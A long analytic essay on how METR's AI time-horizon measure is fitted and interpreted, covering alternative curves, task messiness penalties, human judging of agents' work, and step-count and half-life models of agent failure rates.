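The analyst also has to know what share of real work is messy. In the example, a share of 30% gives a score of 68%, and a share of 70% gives 52%. METR's work includes no survey that measures this share, and it would differ between a contractor who writes small programs and a manager who runs a large project. It could also change as people hand their clean tasks to AI and keep the messy ones. Until someone measures it, analysts should report the corrected score as a range, based on a range of possible shares.

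### Different curves

Weights change how much each task counts, while a new curve changes how the analyst interpolates between tasks. On 3 March 2026, METR corrected its own curve by removing the effect of a penalty on steep slopes. Analysts use such penalties, known as regularisation, to keep a curve from fitting noise, but this one made every curve too flat. It raised the 50% horizon for strong models and tended to lower it for weak ones. The correction accounts for the fall of up to 20% in recent models' 50% horizons.

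In his note for METR, Barry followed that correction by looking for other choices that might matter. He tried 11 alternatives to the standard fit, including curves with thicker tails, a single slope for all models, and methods that assume no particular shape. He also varied the tasks and their lengths.

| Change | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Other reasonable curves | Up to 35% lower for recent models | Up to 100% higher |
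| Private tasks only | Mostly within 5–10%, but 40% lower for Claude Opus 4.6 | Lower for most recent models |
| Correction for random errors in task lengths | About 30% lower for the best models, with 0–60% possible | About 20% higher, with 0–50% possible |
| No task counted as longer than eight hours | 10–15% lower for recent models | Little change |
| No diversity weights | Less than 10% either way | Less than 10% either way |
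| A different sample of tasks | Often a factor of two either way | Not given separately |

The sample of tasks is the largest source of uncertainty, and METR's published confidence intervals already cover it. A few tasks can change a result substantially. Leaving out the public tasks lowered Opus 4.6's horizon from about 12 hours to just over seven, and the drop came almost entirely from four RE-Bench problems. Opus 4.6 succeeded in 86 to 100% of runs on those problems, while its predecessor succeeded in at most half. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on any of the public tasks, and Barry thought the successes looked genuine because the model is good at optimisation problems in general.

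Random errors in task lengths had little effect on 50% horizons before Claude Opus 4.5, but they matter when a model's horizon is close to the length of the suite's longest tasks. Barry estimated that 80% of experts' estimates fall within a factor of four of the true length. METR has therefore probably overestimated the length of the tasks that appear longest, and a model that solves them gets too much credit. After a rough correction for this, four curves put the horizon of Opus 4.6 between 6.8 and 7.9 hours, compared with 12 hours in the standard fit. Barry warned against relying on these numbers because the correction adds more noise to the data and extrapolates backwards.

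Most of the alternatives reduce the 50% horizons of the strongest models, so the published values are probably too high. The error has a modest effect on forecasts of when models will reach a given length. If Opus 4.6's horizon is 7.6 hours instead of 12, the difference is about two thirds of a doubling, or less than three months at the recent rate. But an error confined to the newest models also exaggerates recent growth. Between August 2025 and February 2026, the best horizon rose from 214 minutes for GPT-5 to 12 hours for Opus 4.6, which implies a doubling time of 3.4 months. If the true figure for Opus 4.6 was 7.6 hours and GPT-5's stays the same, the doubling time was 5.5 months. Two models are too few to establish the growth rate, but the comparison shows why an apparent change in the rate among the newest models is less reliable than the long-run trend.

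### When better results lower the horizon

Barry also found that the standard fit can give a model a shorter time horizon when its results improve. When he changed all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks shorter than 15 minutes to successes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine.

The cause is that a single slope has to describe both very short and very long tasks. The real Opus 4.6 occasionally failed tasks that should have been trivial for it. A steep curve gives such failures almost no probability, so each one counts heavily against a steep curve. The program therefore fits a flatter curve, which gives them a higher probability.

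The published figures imply a slope of about 0.41 per doubling of task length for the real data and about 0.65 for the altered data. On a one-minute task, the real-data curve predicts a 2% failure rate and the steeper altered-data curve about 0.3%. The curves cross at around five and a half hours, where both predict 61% success. The steeper curve predicts more success on tasks shorter than that and less on longer ones. Its 80% horizon is therefore almost twice as long, at more than two hours compared with about 70 minutes, but its 50% horizon is shorter.

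The altered data contain no new information about ten-hour tasks. The horizon moved because the suite has no tasks over 30 hours, so short tasks have too much influence over the far end of the curve. Among the models Barry checked, only Opus 4.6's horizon dropped substantially, probably because it was closest to the length of the suite's longest tasks.

One reasonable repair is to cap the predicted success rate at 99.5%, so that an occasional failure on an easy task is no longer nearly impossible under the fitted curve. Another is to give all models the same slope. Barry compared the options by leaving out one family of tasks at a time and predicting the results on it. The shared slope gave the best predictions, which suggests that METR's separate slopes mostly add noise. It also means that improving on hard tasks can no longer lower a model's 80% horizon.

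### A curve that can bend

A shared slope still assumes that every doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian tested that assumption on the 228 tasks of TH1.1 and 26 AI models. They replaced the logarithm of human time with a function f that the data could shape:

log(p/(1 − p)) = a − b·f(log₂ t)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the human time, a is the model's ability and b is the slope, which all models share. In the standard approach, f is a straight line. Nguyen and Fithian used a monotone spline, a smooth curve made of joined pieces that can bend but never go down. A second version also estimated the difficulty of each task and allowed for similarities within families.

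The fitted function rises steadily over most of the range but is nearly flat from two to 30 minutes, where tasks that take people longer are hardly any harder for AI models. Going from a three-minute to a 30-minute horizon therefore takes much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart.

Fixed overheads, which make a task longer without making the problem harder, may explain part of the flat stretch. Kwa and colleagues watched recordings of 50 human attempts and found that, on tasks of five to 15 minutes, people spent between 25% and 75% of their time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer.

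Nguyen and Fithian tested whether the bend also improved predictions of results not used in the fitting. They divided the 79 task families into five groups, fitted each statistical model on four and predicted the results in the fifth. They judged the predictions with four scores and three sets of weights, making 12 comparisons. Both of their versions had better average scores than the shared-slope logistic curve in all 12, and that curve scored better than METR's own method in 11. The advantage came mainly from AI models with horizons between two and 15 minutes, such as those of the GPT-4 era. For most individual AI models the difference was inconclusive, and for the strongest the curves nearly coincide.

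The new method therefore improves the chart's earlier points more than its latest ones. Even the earlier points hold up fairly well without it. When Nguyen and Fithian plotted each model's ability on a rescaled axis, without converting it back into hours, the abilities matched METR's published horizons almost exactly (R² = 0.996). METR's straight-line fit seems to measure general ability on its tasks well, but its labels in minutes are misleading where the true relationship is flat.

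*BRIDGE* (2026) finds more support for the straight line. Its item response model estimates task difficulty from the results of AI models, and the logarithm of human time explains 81% of the variation in difficulty on METR's tasks. The two findings are compatible, because a line can fit well from one second to 30 hours and still miss a bend in the middle. *BRIDGE* also predicts human times from difficulty. On Cybench, a set of cybersecurity challenges, 92% of its predictions were within a factor of two of the recorded human times. Such predictions could be an inexpensive check on experts' estimates for long tasks, but they could not replace human baselines there, because they assume that the line continues beyond the tasks that people have completed.

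Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why it should. If tasks between 40 and 400 hours lay on another flat stretch, a model's horizon could grow tenfold with little improvement in the model. If they lay on a steep stretch, real progress could look like stagnation. A spline can show either pattern only after people have built and timed the tasks.

### Horizons at 99%

Many employers care more about 99% reliability than about 50%, but estimates of a 99% horizon would depend largely on the choice of curve. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) compares a logistic curve with an exponential one on a website's mathematical programming problems. In the exponential curve, each extra hour of human work multiplies the chance of success by the same factor. Both curves rank the models alike and give horizons of similar size, but they can differ greatly at high reliability. For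 a model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours, a logistic curve with the slope of Opus 4.6 puts the 99% horizon at 18 seconds, while an exponential curve puts it at about ten minutes.

Only direct evidence can decide between such figures, and collecting it takes many tasks. A model that fails on 9.5% of tasks of a certain length still has a one-in-20 chance of solving all 30 in a sample. With 300 tasks, a model that fails on 1% has the same chance of a perfect score, which is why Kwa's estimate of about 300 tasks per length range is reasonable. If each range covers a factor of four, a suite from one second to 30 hours needs about 2,500 tasks, 11 times as many as TH1.1. Extra runs on the existing tasks can't replace new tasks, because models so often get the same result each time they repeat a task.

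Broken tasks would make a suite of any size unreliable. Kwa's note for METR describes an extreme case in which 2% of tasks are broken, so even a perfect model scores only 98% and its 99% horizon is zero. Reweighting makes the shortage of tasks worse because the result then depends mostly on fewer of them.

Even 80% horizons are disputed. In *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (2026), the statistical blogger Jonas Moss argued that METR's 80% figures were off by an order of magnitude. Part of the dispute is over how to treat tasks of equal length but unequal difficulty. If a model has a 99% chance of success on half of all one-hour tasks and a 61% chance on the other half, its average is 80%, but it isn't 80% reliable on either half. A statistician who does some work with METR agreed with Moss that the 80% horizon should use the average. An employer who can tell the two halves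 apart would learn more from their separate success rates than from the average.

### Errors that no formula can remove

Different weights and curves can only use the results METR already has. The pseudonymous blogger shash42 pointed out in *How to game the METR plot* (2025) that METR's data contained just 14 tasks between one and four hours long, the range in which the best horizons lay that year. The tasks' topics were public, so a developer could raise its model's horizon by training on similar problems, perhaps without meaning to. Doubling the weight of one of those tasks makes the result depend more on that task without adding evidence.

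Errors in the human times are just as hard to correct afterwards. Kwa and colleagues applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues with annotators' estimates of how long each would take to fix. They hired people to fix four issues that the annotators had put at under 15 minutes, and the fixes took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. Because the annotators underestimated the time for easy tasks more than for hard ones, weaker models got horizons that were too short and growth looked too fast. The benchmark gave a doubling time of around 70 days, compared with 143 days on METR's tasks for models from 2024. These errors may account for much of that difference, and no choice of curve would have revealed them without the new timings.

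Scoring can also be wrong. In March 2026, METR researchers found that maintainers would reject roughly half of recent AI agents' SWE-bench Verified solutions that had passed the automatic tests, according to METR's *Notes*. If automatic scoring counts unusable work as a success, a weighted average of the scores will repeat the error.

METR could easily adopt a shared slope and separate horizons for each field, and both changes would make the published figures more trustworthy. For the newest models, the better curves would change 50% horizons by tens of per cent and most forecasts by a few months. Making the horizon represent real work would take more effort, because METR would first need messier tasks, some of them judged by humans, and a survey of how common such work is.

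## Does task messiness predict success better than length alone?

Length and messiness together predict a model's success better than length alone, at least on the tasks METR rated in 2025. Two tasks that each take a person two hours can differ in how clear their goals are, how soon a mistake shows up and whether anyone can undo it. It is less certain how much these differences matter, because METR's original suite had few messy tasks and no very messy ones.

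### How METR rated its tasks

Kwa and colleagues read the records of 63 failed runs, 31 by a 2023 version of GPT-4 and 32 by o1. GPT-4 got stuck repeating a failed action in 12 of its runs, while o1 did so in only two. Half of o1's failures came from abandoning the task too early. The two sets of failures aren't directly comparable, because o1 failed on harder tasks. But the researchers noticed that agents still did badly where they got no clear feedback or had to seek out information. An error message can stop a model from repeating a bad step, but it doesn't help the model judge whether its work is good enough.

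To put a number on such differences, Kwa and colleagues chose 16 features that they expected to set real work apart from test tasks and to affect how well AI agents do. Six of them are listed here with invented examples:

- Irreversible mistakes: a careless command deletes customer records that have no backup.
- A changing environment: other programmers keep editing the code during a repair.
- A limited resource: the budget covers only three runs of an expensive experiment.
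- Real-time coordination: two engineers must switch over their systems at the same moment.
- A novel situation: no manual or earlier case describes the fault.
- A real-world source: the job comes from an actual project, and nobody has tidied it up for a test.

METR scored a task's messiness from 0 to 16 by counting how many of 16 features it had. It rated the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks but not the SWAA steps, which take a few seconds. Converting a folder of files according to a written specification might score zero or one, while restoring a live payment system during an outage could score six or more, since it can have every feature listed above.

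A total is easy to explain, but it gives all 16 features equal weight. A task can score four in 1,820 ways, and a model might do well on some of those combinations and badly on others.

Messy work also takes people longer, so if a vague brief adds an hour to a person's work, the human baseline already includes that hour. The messiness penalty is therefore only the drop in a model's success beyond what the added time predicts. Task length can capture much of the effect of messiness. For example, METR's contractors took far longer than maintainers to make the same fixes, and models' results were in line with the contractors' times.

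### What the 2025 regression found

For each task, Kwa and colleagues took the models' success rate and subtracted the rate predicted from the task's length. They then fitted a straight line relating this difference to the messiness score. The line had a slope of b = −0.081 and an R² of 0.251.

The slope means that each extra feature goes with a success rate about eight percentage points lower. Suppose the estimate from length alone is a 60% chance of success. If the task has the average number of features, 3.2, the estimate stays near 60%. With five features, it drops to about 45%.

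R² is the share of the variation that a line accounts for, so messiness accounted for a quarter of the variation that length had left unexplained. Since length accounted for about 80% of the variation between tasks in the full suite, adding messiness might raise the total to roughly 85%. This estimate is rough because the 80% figure also covers the SWAA tasks, which have no messiness scores. Length predicts success far better than messiness does across a suite that runs from one second to 30 hours, but messiness matters much more among tasks of similar length.

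In the same suite, models' success rates jump at the boundary between the SWAA tasks, which are single steps, and the longer HCAST tasks, which are whole pieces of work. A smooth curve based on task length can't reproduce that jump, so the form of a task seems to matter as well as its length.

If the roughly 100 rated tasks were independent, the slope's 95% confidence interval would run from about five to 11 percentage points per feature. Tasks from the same family resemble each other, so the true interval is wider. The result is still good evidence that messiness matters within the range METR covered.

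Much of the work that forecasters care about, such as writing a research paper, has more than eight messiness features, the top of that range. A task with 12 features has almost nine more than the average, so the interval would put its success rate about 45 to 95 percentage points below what its length predicts. If length predicts 60%, most of those drops are impossible because a success rate can't fall below zero.

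Some features hardly vary across the suite. In a passage that Transformer quotes, Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that no task involves other autonomous agents and that few involve penalties for mistakes or a scarce resource that matters. The data therefore can't show how much having to coordinate with another agent hurts a model's performance.

The choice of tasks may also hide part of the messiness penalty. In Kwa's note on the limits of time horizons, METR (2026) acknowledges that, like most benchmark developers, it mostly makes tasks that models can't do yet but may manage within one or two years. A task that is long, technically hard and very messy falls outside that window. The messy tasks in a suite will therefore tend to be easier in other ways, which makes messiness look less harmful than it is.

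A correlation between messiness and length would have a similar effect. If messy tasks tend to be longer, subtracting the effect of length first also removes some of the effect of messiness. With a correlation of 0.5, the estimated slope for messiness would be about a quarter too small.

### Adding messiness to the curve

A straight line in percentage points eventually predicts success rates below zero. The logistic curve avoids this, and an analyst needs only one new term to include messiness in it:

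P(success) = σ(α(log₂ h − log₂ t) − βΔm)

The symbols h, t and α mean the same as before. Δm is the task's messiness score minus the average score, and β is the penalty for each point. When a task has average messiness, Δm is zero and the formula is the same as METR's. A cleaner-than-average task has a negative Δm, which raises the predicted success rate.

Suppose h = 8 hours, t = 2 hours, α = 0.6 and β = 0.4. The task is two doublings shorter than the horizon, so at average messiness the chance of success is σ(0.6 × 2) = σ(1.2), or 77%. If the task is three points messier than average, the penalty is 0.4 × 3 = 1.2, which cancels the advantage of its shorter length and reduces the chance to σ(0), or 50%. The model's horizon for tasks that messy is therefore two hours, a quarter of its horizon for tasks of average messiness.

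In general, the horizon at a given level of messiness is h × 2^(−βΔm/α). In this example, each extra point of messiness shortens the horizon by two thirds of a doubling, or 37%. If horizons double every four months, models will reach any given length about eight months later on tasks three points messier than average.

The 2025 regression gives a rough idea of a realistic β. A logistic curve is steepest where the chance of success is 50%, and each point of messiness changes that chance by about β/4 there. An average drop of 8.1 percentage points per feature therefore implies a β of at least 0.32, and more if many success rates are far from 50%.

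If α is again 0.6 and β is 0.32, a model with a 16-hour horizon on tasks of average messiness would have a horizon of just under two hours on tasks with nine features and about 12 minutes on tasks with 15, the two ends of METR's range for a research paper. These estimates depend heavily on β. They are also extrapolated from tasks with eight features or fewer, and the penalty could easily level off or steepen beyond that point.

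The extended formula predicts a separate success rate for each task, whereas reweighting a suite by its mix of clean and messy work changes only the average. The formula also needs the right curve for length. If tasks in the flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found between two and 30 minutes were unusually clean or messy, the error in the curve would bias β. An analyst could avoid this by replacing log₂ t with Nguyen and Fithian's fitted function and estimating the effects of length and messiness together.

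### When people judge the work

A task can look tidy and still have messy standards of success. SWE-bench Verified takes its issues from large open-source projects such as Django and matplotlib, and its makers kept only well-specified issues that a program could check. Yet in METR's March 2026 study, maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests. Tests check whether the code behaves as required, but maintainers may also care whether it is readable, fits the rest of the project and will be easy to change later.

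METR concluded only that a naive reading of benchmark scores can overstate how useful agents are without further elicitation (work to get the best out of a model) or human feedback. Feedback matters because human contributors normally revise their changes after a maintainer comments on them. An agent given such comments might fix many of its rejected changes too.

If maintainers rejected half of all passing changes, whatever the length of the task, the better model would seem to be penalized more when the effect is measured in task length. A model that passed the tests 80% of the time would get 40% of its work accepted. With α = 0.6, that lowers its chance of success as much as making the task three doublings longer. A model that passed 95% of the time would get 47.5% accepted, which is like adding five doublings. Neither model would have a 50% horizon for accepted work, because even a perfect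 record on the tests would bring acceptance only up to 50%.

METR moved further from automatic scoring with the judgement tasks in the November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues. These tasks bear on the automation of AI research, and Newsroom America describes two of them. In the evaluation-design task, METR's staff scored the models' designs and found none useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

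These results show that models that can finish a week's worth of programming may still fail at work that depends on judgement. They are weaker evidence that messiness is a separate cause of failure, because the tasks also differ from programming in subject. Models may be bad at philosophy for reasons unrelated to unclear goals. The evaluation-design result also depends on the standards of a few specialists judging work in their own field. That evidence would be strongest if other people given the same brief produced designs that the staff could use.

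Human judgement also adds noise. Lee points out that people may disagree about whether real work was done well, even after it is finished. If a judge gives the wrong verdict 10% of the time, a true success rate of 90% looks like 82%, and a true rate of 10% looks like 18%. These errors flatten the curve, which can make a model look less reliable on easy tasks and more capable on hard ones. Using several judges per task would reduce the problem but make each result more expensive.

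### Does the penalty stay constant?

Forecasts depend less on the size of the messiness penalty than on whether it changes over time. A constant penalty shortens the horizon for messy tasks but not its doubling time, so progress on them follows the same path after a delay. If the penalty grows, the doubling time lengthens and the delay increases every year.

The table extends the invented example, starting from a horizon of eight hours for average tasks and two hours for messy ones. The horizon for average tasks doubles every four months. The last column assumes the gap grows by one doubling a year.

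| Years from now | Average tasks | Messy tasks, constant penalty | Messy tasks, growing penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 hours | 2 hours | 2 hours |
| 1 | 64 hours | 16 hours | 8 hours |
| 2 | 512 hours | 128 hours | 32 hours |
| 3 | 4,096 hours | 1,024 hours | 128 hours |

If the messiness penalty stays constant, the time horizon on messy tasks passes 167 hours, or one working month, early in the third year. If the penalty grows, the horizon is still under a working month after three years, even though models can by then handle average tasks that take people about two years.

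Kwa and colleagues found no sign that the penalty for messiness was growing. They split the rated tasks into a less messy half and a messier half, and performance improved at a similar rate in both, with no plateau among the messier tasks. This is the best direct evidence for a constant penalty, and it supports using METR's trend for work somewhat messier than METR's tasks.

The test could easily have missed a change, though. Tasks averaged 3.2 features, so a task could probably enter the messier half with only three or four, and the two halves may not have been very different. The sample was also small, with about 50 tasks in each half. If each model always or never solves a given task, and results for different models have a correlation of 0.73 (the average in METR's data), the change in the gap between the halves from one model to another has a standard error of up to seven percentage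 points. The test could therefore miss a gap that widened by ten points.

The penalty could also plausibly grow. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding its successful attempts, has driven much of the recent progress in coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answer. Newsroom America notes that it is harder to use when success is ill-defined or slow to appear, as in choosing a new research direction. If developers keep getting most of their gains from automatic rewards, models should improve faster on clean tasks than on messy ones. Naam argues, based on companies' records of their own work, that the gap is already widening.

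The November judgement tasks provide some evidence of progress on messy work. Newer models such as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 were "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, while models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". This improvement is hard to reconcile with the finding that none of the designs was useful, unless the bar is lower than practical usefulness. The two verbal ratings also can't be used to calculate a doubling time.

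Even a constant penalty per messy feature can slow the trend for real work if longer jobs are also messier. Suppose each doubling of task length adds half a feature. With α = 0.6 and β = 0.4, a doubling adds 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8 to a task's difficulty instead of 0.6. Models must then improve by a third more to double their horizon, so a doubling time of four months becomes 5.3 months. METR's trend already reflects any such link within its own suite. But if month-long projects usually have a dozen messy features and METR's longest tasks have five or six, progress on real work will be slower than METR's trend suggests.

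### Letting AI models rate the tasks

Rating tasks for messiness by hand is slow, so researchers have begun to use language models instead. The model reads each task and scores it for features such as vague goals or missing feedback. Researchers then check whether these scores, combined with the time the task takes humans, predict success better than time alone.

An AI judge can apply the same instructions to thousands of tasks, including descriptions of real jobs that nobody has turned into test items. That could help show how messy ordinary work is, which METR's suite can't measure. But short descriptions may leave out the details that make a job messy, such as a colleague who keeps changing the requirements.

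The ratings can also be circular. If an AI judge rates a task as vague mainly because it looks hard, its score will predict failure but reveal little about vagueness. Researchers can check for this by giving the judge pairs of tasks with equally clear instructions but very different technical difficulty. A judge that measures clarity should give both tasks in a pair about the same score.

When ratings are easy to collect, an analyst may test many features and keep whichever seem to work, which risks false positives. If the analyst tests 20 irrelevant features at the usual 5% significance level, there is a 64% chance that at least one will seem to matter. Testing the features on task families left out of the fitting, as Nguyen and Fithian did with their curves, reduces this risk somewhat. The analyst may then be able to choose the next feature to rate by looking at the tasks that the formula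 still predicts badly.

Passing this test shows only that a feature predicts success on the tasks in the suite. Having an AI judge rate a thousand clean tasks will reveal small differences in messiness, but not how models handle a project with unclear goals, several colleagues and no second chances.

### Can difficulty be reduced to time?

Some critics reject hours as a measure of difficulty, even with a correction for messiness. Shovelling snow, calculating digits of pi by hand and winning over a hostile colleague might each take a person eight hours, but they have almost nothing else in common. On this view, success on eight-hour programming tasks is weak evidence of ability on eight-hour tasks in general, and weaker evidence of the ability to invent new science.

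The critics also argue that a benchmark can include only problems whose answers someone can check, while nobody yet knows how to test for the achievements that would change the world most. Long coding tasks may require several original ideas or just many routine steps. A model could therefore lengthen its horizon by getting better at routine steps without coming any closer to original ideas. METR's messiness list includes novelty, but marking a task as novel doesn't distinguish an unfamiliar file format from an unsolved scientific problem.

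Defenders reply that time horizons describe an observed pattern and don't need a theory of what makes tasks difficult. They compare the trend to scaling laws, which describe how a language model's prediction errors fall as developers use more data and computing power. Smaller errors did bring useful skills, although nobody had proved from first principles that they would. This is a fair defence of extending the trend to more tasks like METR's, but it doesn't justify extending it to very different work. Scaling laws also have much more evidence behind them than time horizons do.

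A more substantial reply explains why hours matter. When typing and other mechanical work take up only a small part of a task, a longer task usually requires more planning, trial and error, and revision. The number of possible paths grows very quickly with the number of steps, so staying on a sensible path for many hours takes skill. Shovelling and digits of pi are poor counterexamples because they repeat one step, and METR excludes such work by requiring the parts of a task to depend on each other. The argument makes it reasonable to treat length as part of difficulty, but not all of it, since someone who knows the right theorem may solve in minutes a problem that takes everyone else a week.

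Critics also ask whether the measure helps explain differences between people, the only capable agents that anyone understands well. If it doesn't, that would be a reason for caution, but the measure could still work for AI. Working memory limits what people can do and varies with their general ability, while a model that can hold a whole book in context may have quite different weaknesses.

Researchers can use the extended formula to test part of this dispute. If hours and messiness capture most of what makes work hard, the formula should stay accurate on new kinds of task. Models should consistently fail on whole groups of tasks that the formula rates as easy if the critics are right. The 40- to 100-fold gap between programming and visual computer use already looks like such a pattern, which suggests that a messiness score would have to be used alongside separate horizons for different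 fields.

### What a messiness model would cost

Messiness scores are more subjective than time measurements, because one rater may call a task novel when another has seen ten like it. Random disagreement between raters makes the messiness penalty look smaller than it is. If 30% of the variation in scores comes from such disagreement, a true β of 0.4 will appear as about 0.28. Having several people rate each task and publishing examples for every feature would help.

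The limited data is another reason to add few parameters. A single penalty β shared by all models adds one parameter, while a separate β for each of the 26 models that Nguyen and Fithian analysed would add 26. A separate penalty for each of the 16 features would leave about five task families per feature in TH1.1. Since METR's separate slopes already seem to add mostly noise, a shared β is the sensible place to start. To test whether the penalty is growing, an analyst could let β change steadily with a model's release date, which adds one more parameter.

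Losing a simple unit would be a bigger problem outside the field, where few managers could score a job against 16 features. With a longer list of attributes, even experts would have trouble saying whether a task suite resembles real work, because few people have an intuitive sense of a task described by eight numbers.

METR could avoid most of this by still measuring horizons in hours but publishing them at two levels of messiness. In the invented example, it would report eight hours for tasks like those in its suite and two hours for tasks with three additional messy features. Forecasters could then follow both trends.

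Measuring a time horizon on messier tasks would require new tasks, some of which METR could make by modifying its existing ones. It could withhold the tests, remove part of the specification or require another agent's consent to each change. Each messy version would keep the subject and most of the technical content of the original, so a difference in results could not be due to the subject. METR would time people on both versions. If models did worse on the messy version than the extra human time predicted, the shortfall would be a direct measure of the messiness penalty. Repeating the comparison with each new generation of models would show whether the penalty was growing.

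## Would counting actions work better than counting human hours?

Counting actions would be cheaper than timing people, and it would connect a task's size more directly to reliability. But nobody has found a definition of an action that works across different kinds of task. Long tasks are plausibly hard because an agent has to complete every step in a chain, such as opening a file, changing a line and running a test. If each step brings another chance of failure, the number of steps might predict success better than the hours a person needs.

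METR's Rein told AXRP that one intuition behind time horizons concerned the number of actions a task requires. He expected that number to correlate with human time, but thought it would be harder to define and estimate.

### How small errors add up

Let p be the probability that an agent gets one step right, and n the number of steps in the task. If the steps succeed or fail independently and a single failure ruins the task, the chance of getting through two steps is p × p, and the chance of getting through all n is:

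P = pⁿ

Taking logarithms gives n = ln s / ln p, the number of steps at which the chance of success equals s. For p = 0.99 and s = 0.5, this is −0.693 / −0.01005, or about 69. An agent that gets 99% of steps right therefore has even odds of finishing a 69-step task.

| Steps the agent gets right | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 69 | 22 |
| 99.5% | 138 | 45 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 |
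| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 |

Halving an agent's error rate per step doubles the length of task it can finish. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) points out that single-step tests can therefore make progress look slow. A rise in accuracy from 99% to 99.5% looks trivial on such a test, but it doubles the horizon. Time horizons can grow exponentially as long as developers keep halving the error rate at regular intervals.

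### Ord's half-life model

Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied the same reasoning to METR's data, with minutes of human work in place of steps. He assumed that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, measured by the time a human would take. Its success rate then declines with task length like a radioactive substance:

P(t) = 2^(−t/h)

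Here h is the 50% time horizon, which acts as the agent's half-life. Doubling a task's length squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work, so repeating what it does in one day doesn't give it a two-day horizon.

The model also predicts that every agent's 80% horizon is about a third of its 50% horizon, because 2^(−t/h) equals 0.8 when t/h = ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 ≈ 0.322. By the same calculation, the 99% horizon should be about a seventieth of the 50% horizon.

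Measuring steps in minutes avoids having to decide where one step ends and the next begins. An hour-long task has the same predicted success rate whether an analyst treats it as one job or as six ten-minute parts. Ord's model also needs only one number per agent, while METR's logistic curve needs two. Ord thought his curve fitted METR's data for six agents about as well as METR's did, but he did not formally compare them.

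His prediction was roughly right for the models of early 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. Kwa and colleagues found ratios somewhat below a third for all their models.

The prediction was much further off for Claude Opus 4.5. METR originally estimated its 50% horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes and its 80% horizon at 27 minutes, about a tenth as long. The half-life model would put the 80% horizon at 93 minutes. It would also predict a 6% failure rate on 27-minute tasks, but the actual rate was 20%, about three times as high.

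Some of this gap may come from METR's curve. The penalty METR removed in March 2026 can't fully explain it, because Claude Opus 4.6 still had a ratio of about 0.1 after the correction. The choice of curve could matter more. If one of the alternatives METR tested both lowered the 50% horizon by 35% and doubled the 80% horizon, a ratio of 0.1 would become 0.3, close to what Ord predicted.

Ord himself gave up the constant failure rate. In February 2026 Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepted a new analysis that had fitted a Weibull curve to the data:

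P(t) = exp(−(t/λ)^k)

The scale λ sets the length of task an agent can manage, and k sets how its failure rate changes during a task. The rate is constant if k = 1, falls if k is below 1, and rises if k is above 1. Every model had a k below 1, usually around 0.6. At 0.6, the 80% horizon is about 15% of the 50% horizon. For people k was 0.37, so their success rate falls more slowly than the models' on very long tasks.

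A ratio of a tenth would require a k of about 0.48, so Ord had expected an unusually low value for Opus 4.5, but the fitted value was similar to those of other models. He suspected that the data for any single model were too noisy to explain the difference.

### Recovery from mistakes and unequal tasks

A falling failure rate would make sense if agents recovered from their mistakes. Under the formula pⁿ, every mistake is fatal, but a programmer who mistypes a command usually sees an error message and tries again. If an agent makes an error on a share e of steps and repairs a share r of those errors, its effective failure rate per step is e(1 − r). With errors on 1% of steps, an agent that repairs none of them has a 50% chance of completing a 69-step task. Repairing half of them raises that length to 138 steps, and repairing nine in ten raises it to 693.

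Two agents with the same accuracy per step can differ tenfold in the length of task they finish if one is better at correcting its errors. Because o1 repeated failed actions far less often than GPT-4, some of the growth in time horizons probably came from models recovering better from errors rather than making fewer. Counting steps alone would not distinguish between these two causes.

Tasks of unequal difficulty can produce the same curve without any recovery. In a hypothetical suite of tasks, an agent has a half-life of one hour on half of the tasks and 16 hours on the rest. Across the suite, its 50% horizon is about three hours and its 80% horizon is about 40 minutes, or 0.22 times as long. Nearly all its successes on long tasks come from the easier group, so the overall failure rate per hour seems to fall as tasks get longer, although it is constant within every task.

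Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote in 2025. In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao (2026) showed that if a logistic curve like METR's has an 80% horizon of no more than a quarter of its 50% horizon, it could have come from tasks whose failure rates are constant but differ from task to task, or from tasks on which the failure rate rises over time. The low ratio for Opus 4.5 is therefore not proof that the model becomes more reliable as a task goes on.

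Running each task twice can show whether the failure rate changes during a task. If the rate is constant, a model with horizon h completes a task of length t with probability 2^(−t/h). The chance of succeeding twice is then 2^(−2t/h), the same as the chance of succeeding once on a task twice as long. Requiring two successes should therefore halve the horizon, even in a suite that mixes easy and hard tasks. The horizon would shrink by more than half if the failure rate fell during tasks, and by less than half if it rose.

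Zhao applied this test to METR's data and found no clear case of a falling rate. On TH1.1, requiring two successes typically shortened the horizon by a factor of about 1.6. Zhao then compared only runs that METR launched in separate batches, because runs from the same batch might share a fault. This comparison pointed to a rising rate for all five of the strongest models on the original suite, and for three of the five models with enough such data on TH1.1.

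The evidence for a rising rate is fragile, though. When Zhao used only the TH1.1 tasks with measured human times, none of the ten strongest models clearly showed a rising rate. The test also assumes that the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length. Even if the rate does rise, the cause could be that errors build on each other as a task goes on, or that difficulty grows faster than human time. Zhao concludes that only experiments with the same task at several lengths can distinguish these explanations.

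### Experiments that control the number of steps

Sinha and colleagues built a task whose length they could set exactly. They gave models a dictionary of five-letter words, each with a whole-number value. In every turn, the model received one or more words, looked up their values and added them to a running total. The researchers supplied the plan and all the necessary facts, so a model could fail only by making mistakes in carrying out the plan.

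All but the smallest models had almost perfect accuracy on the first step. But when they had to answer without writing out any reasoning, even the best of the first group, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns. A constant error rate would have to be about 4.5% per step to produce that result. That is far higher than the error rate on the first step, so the models must have made mistakes more often as they went along.

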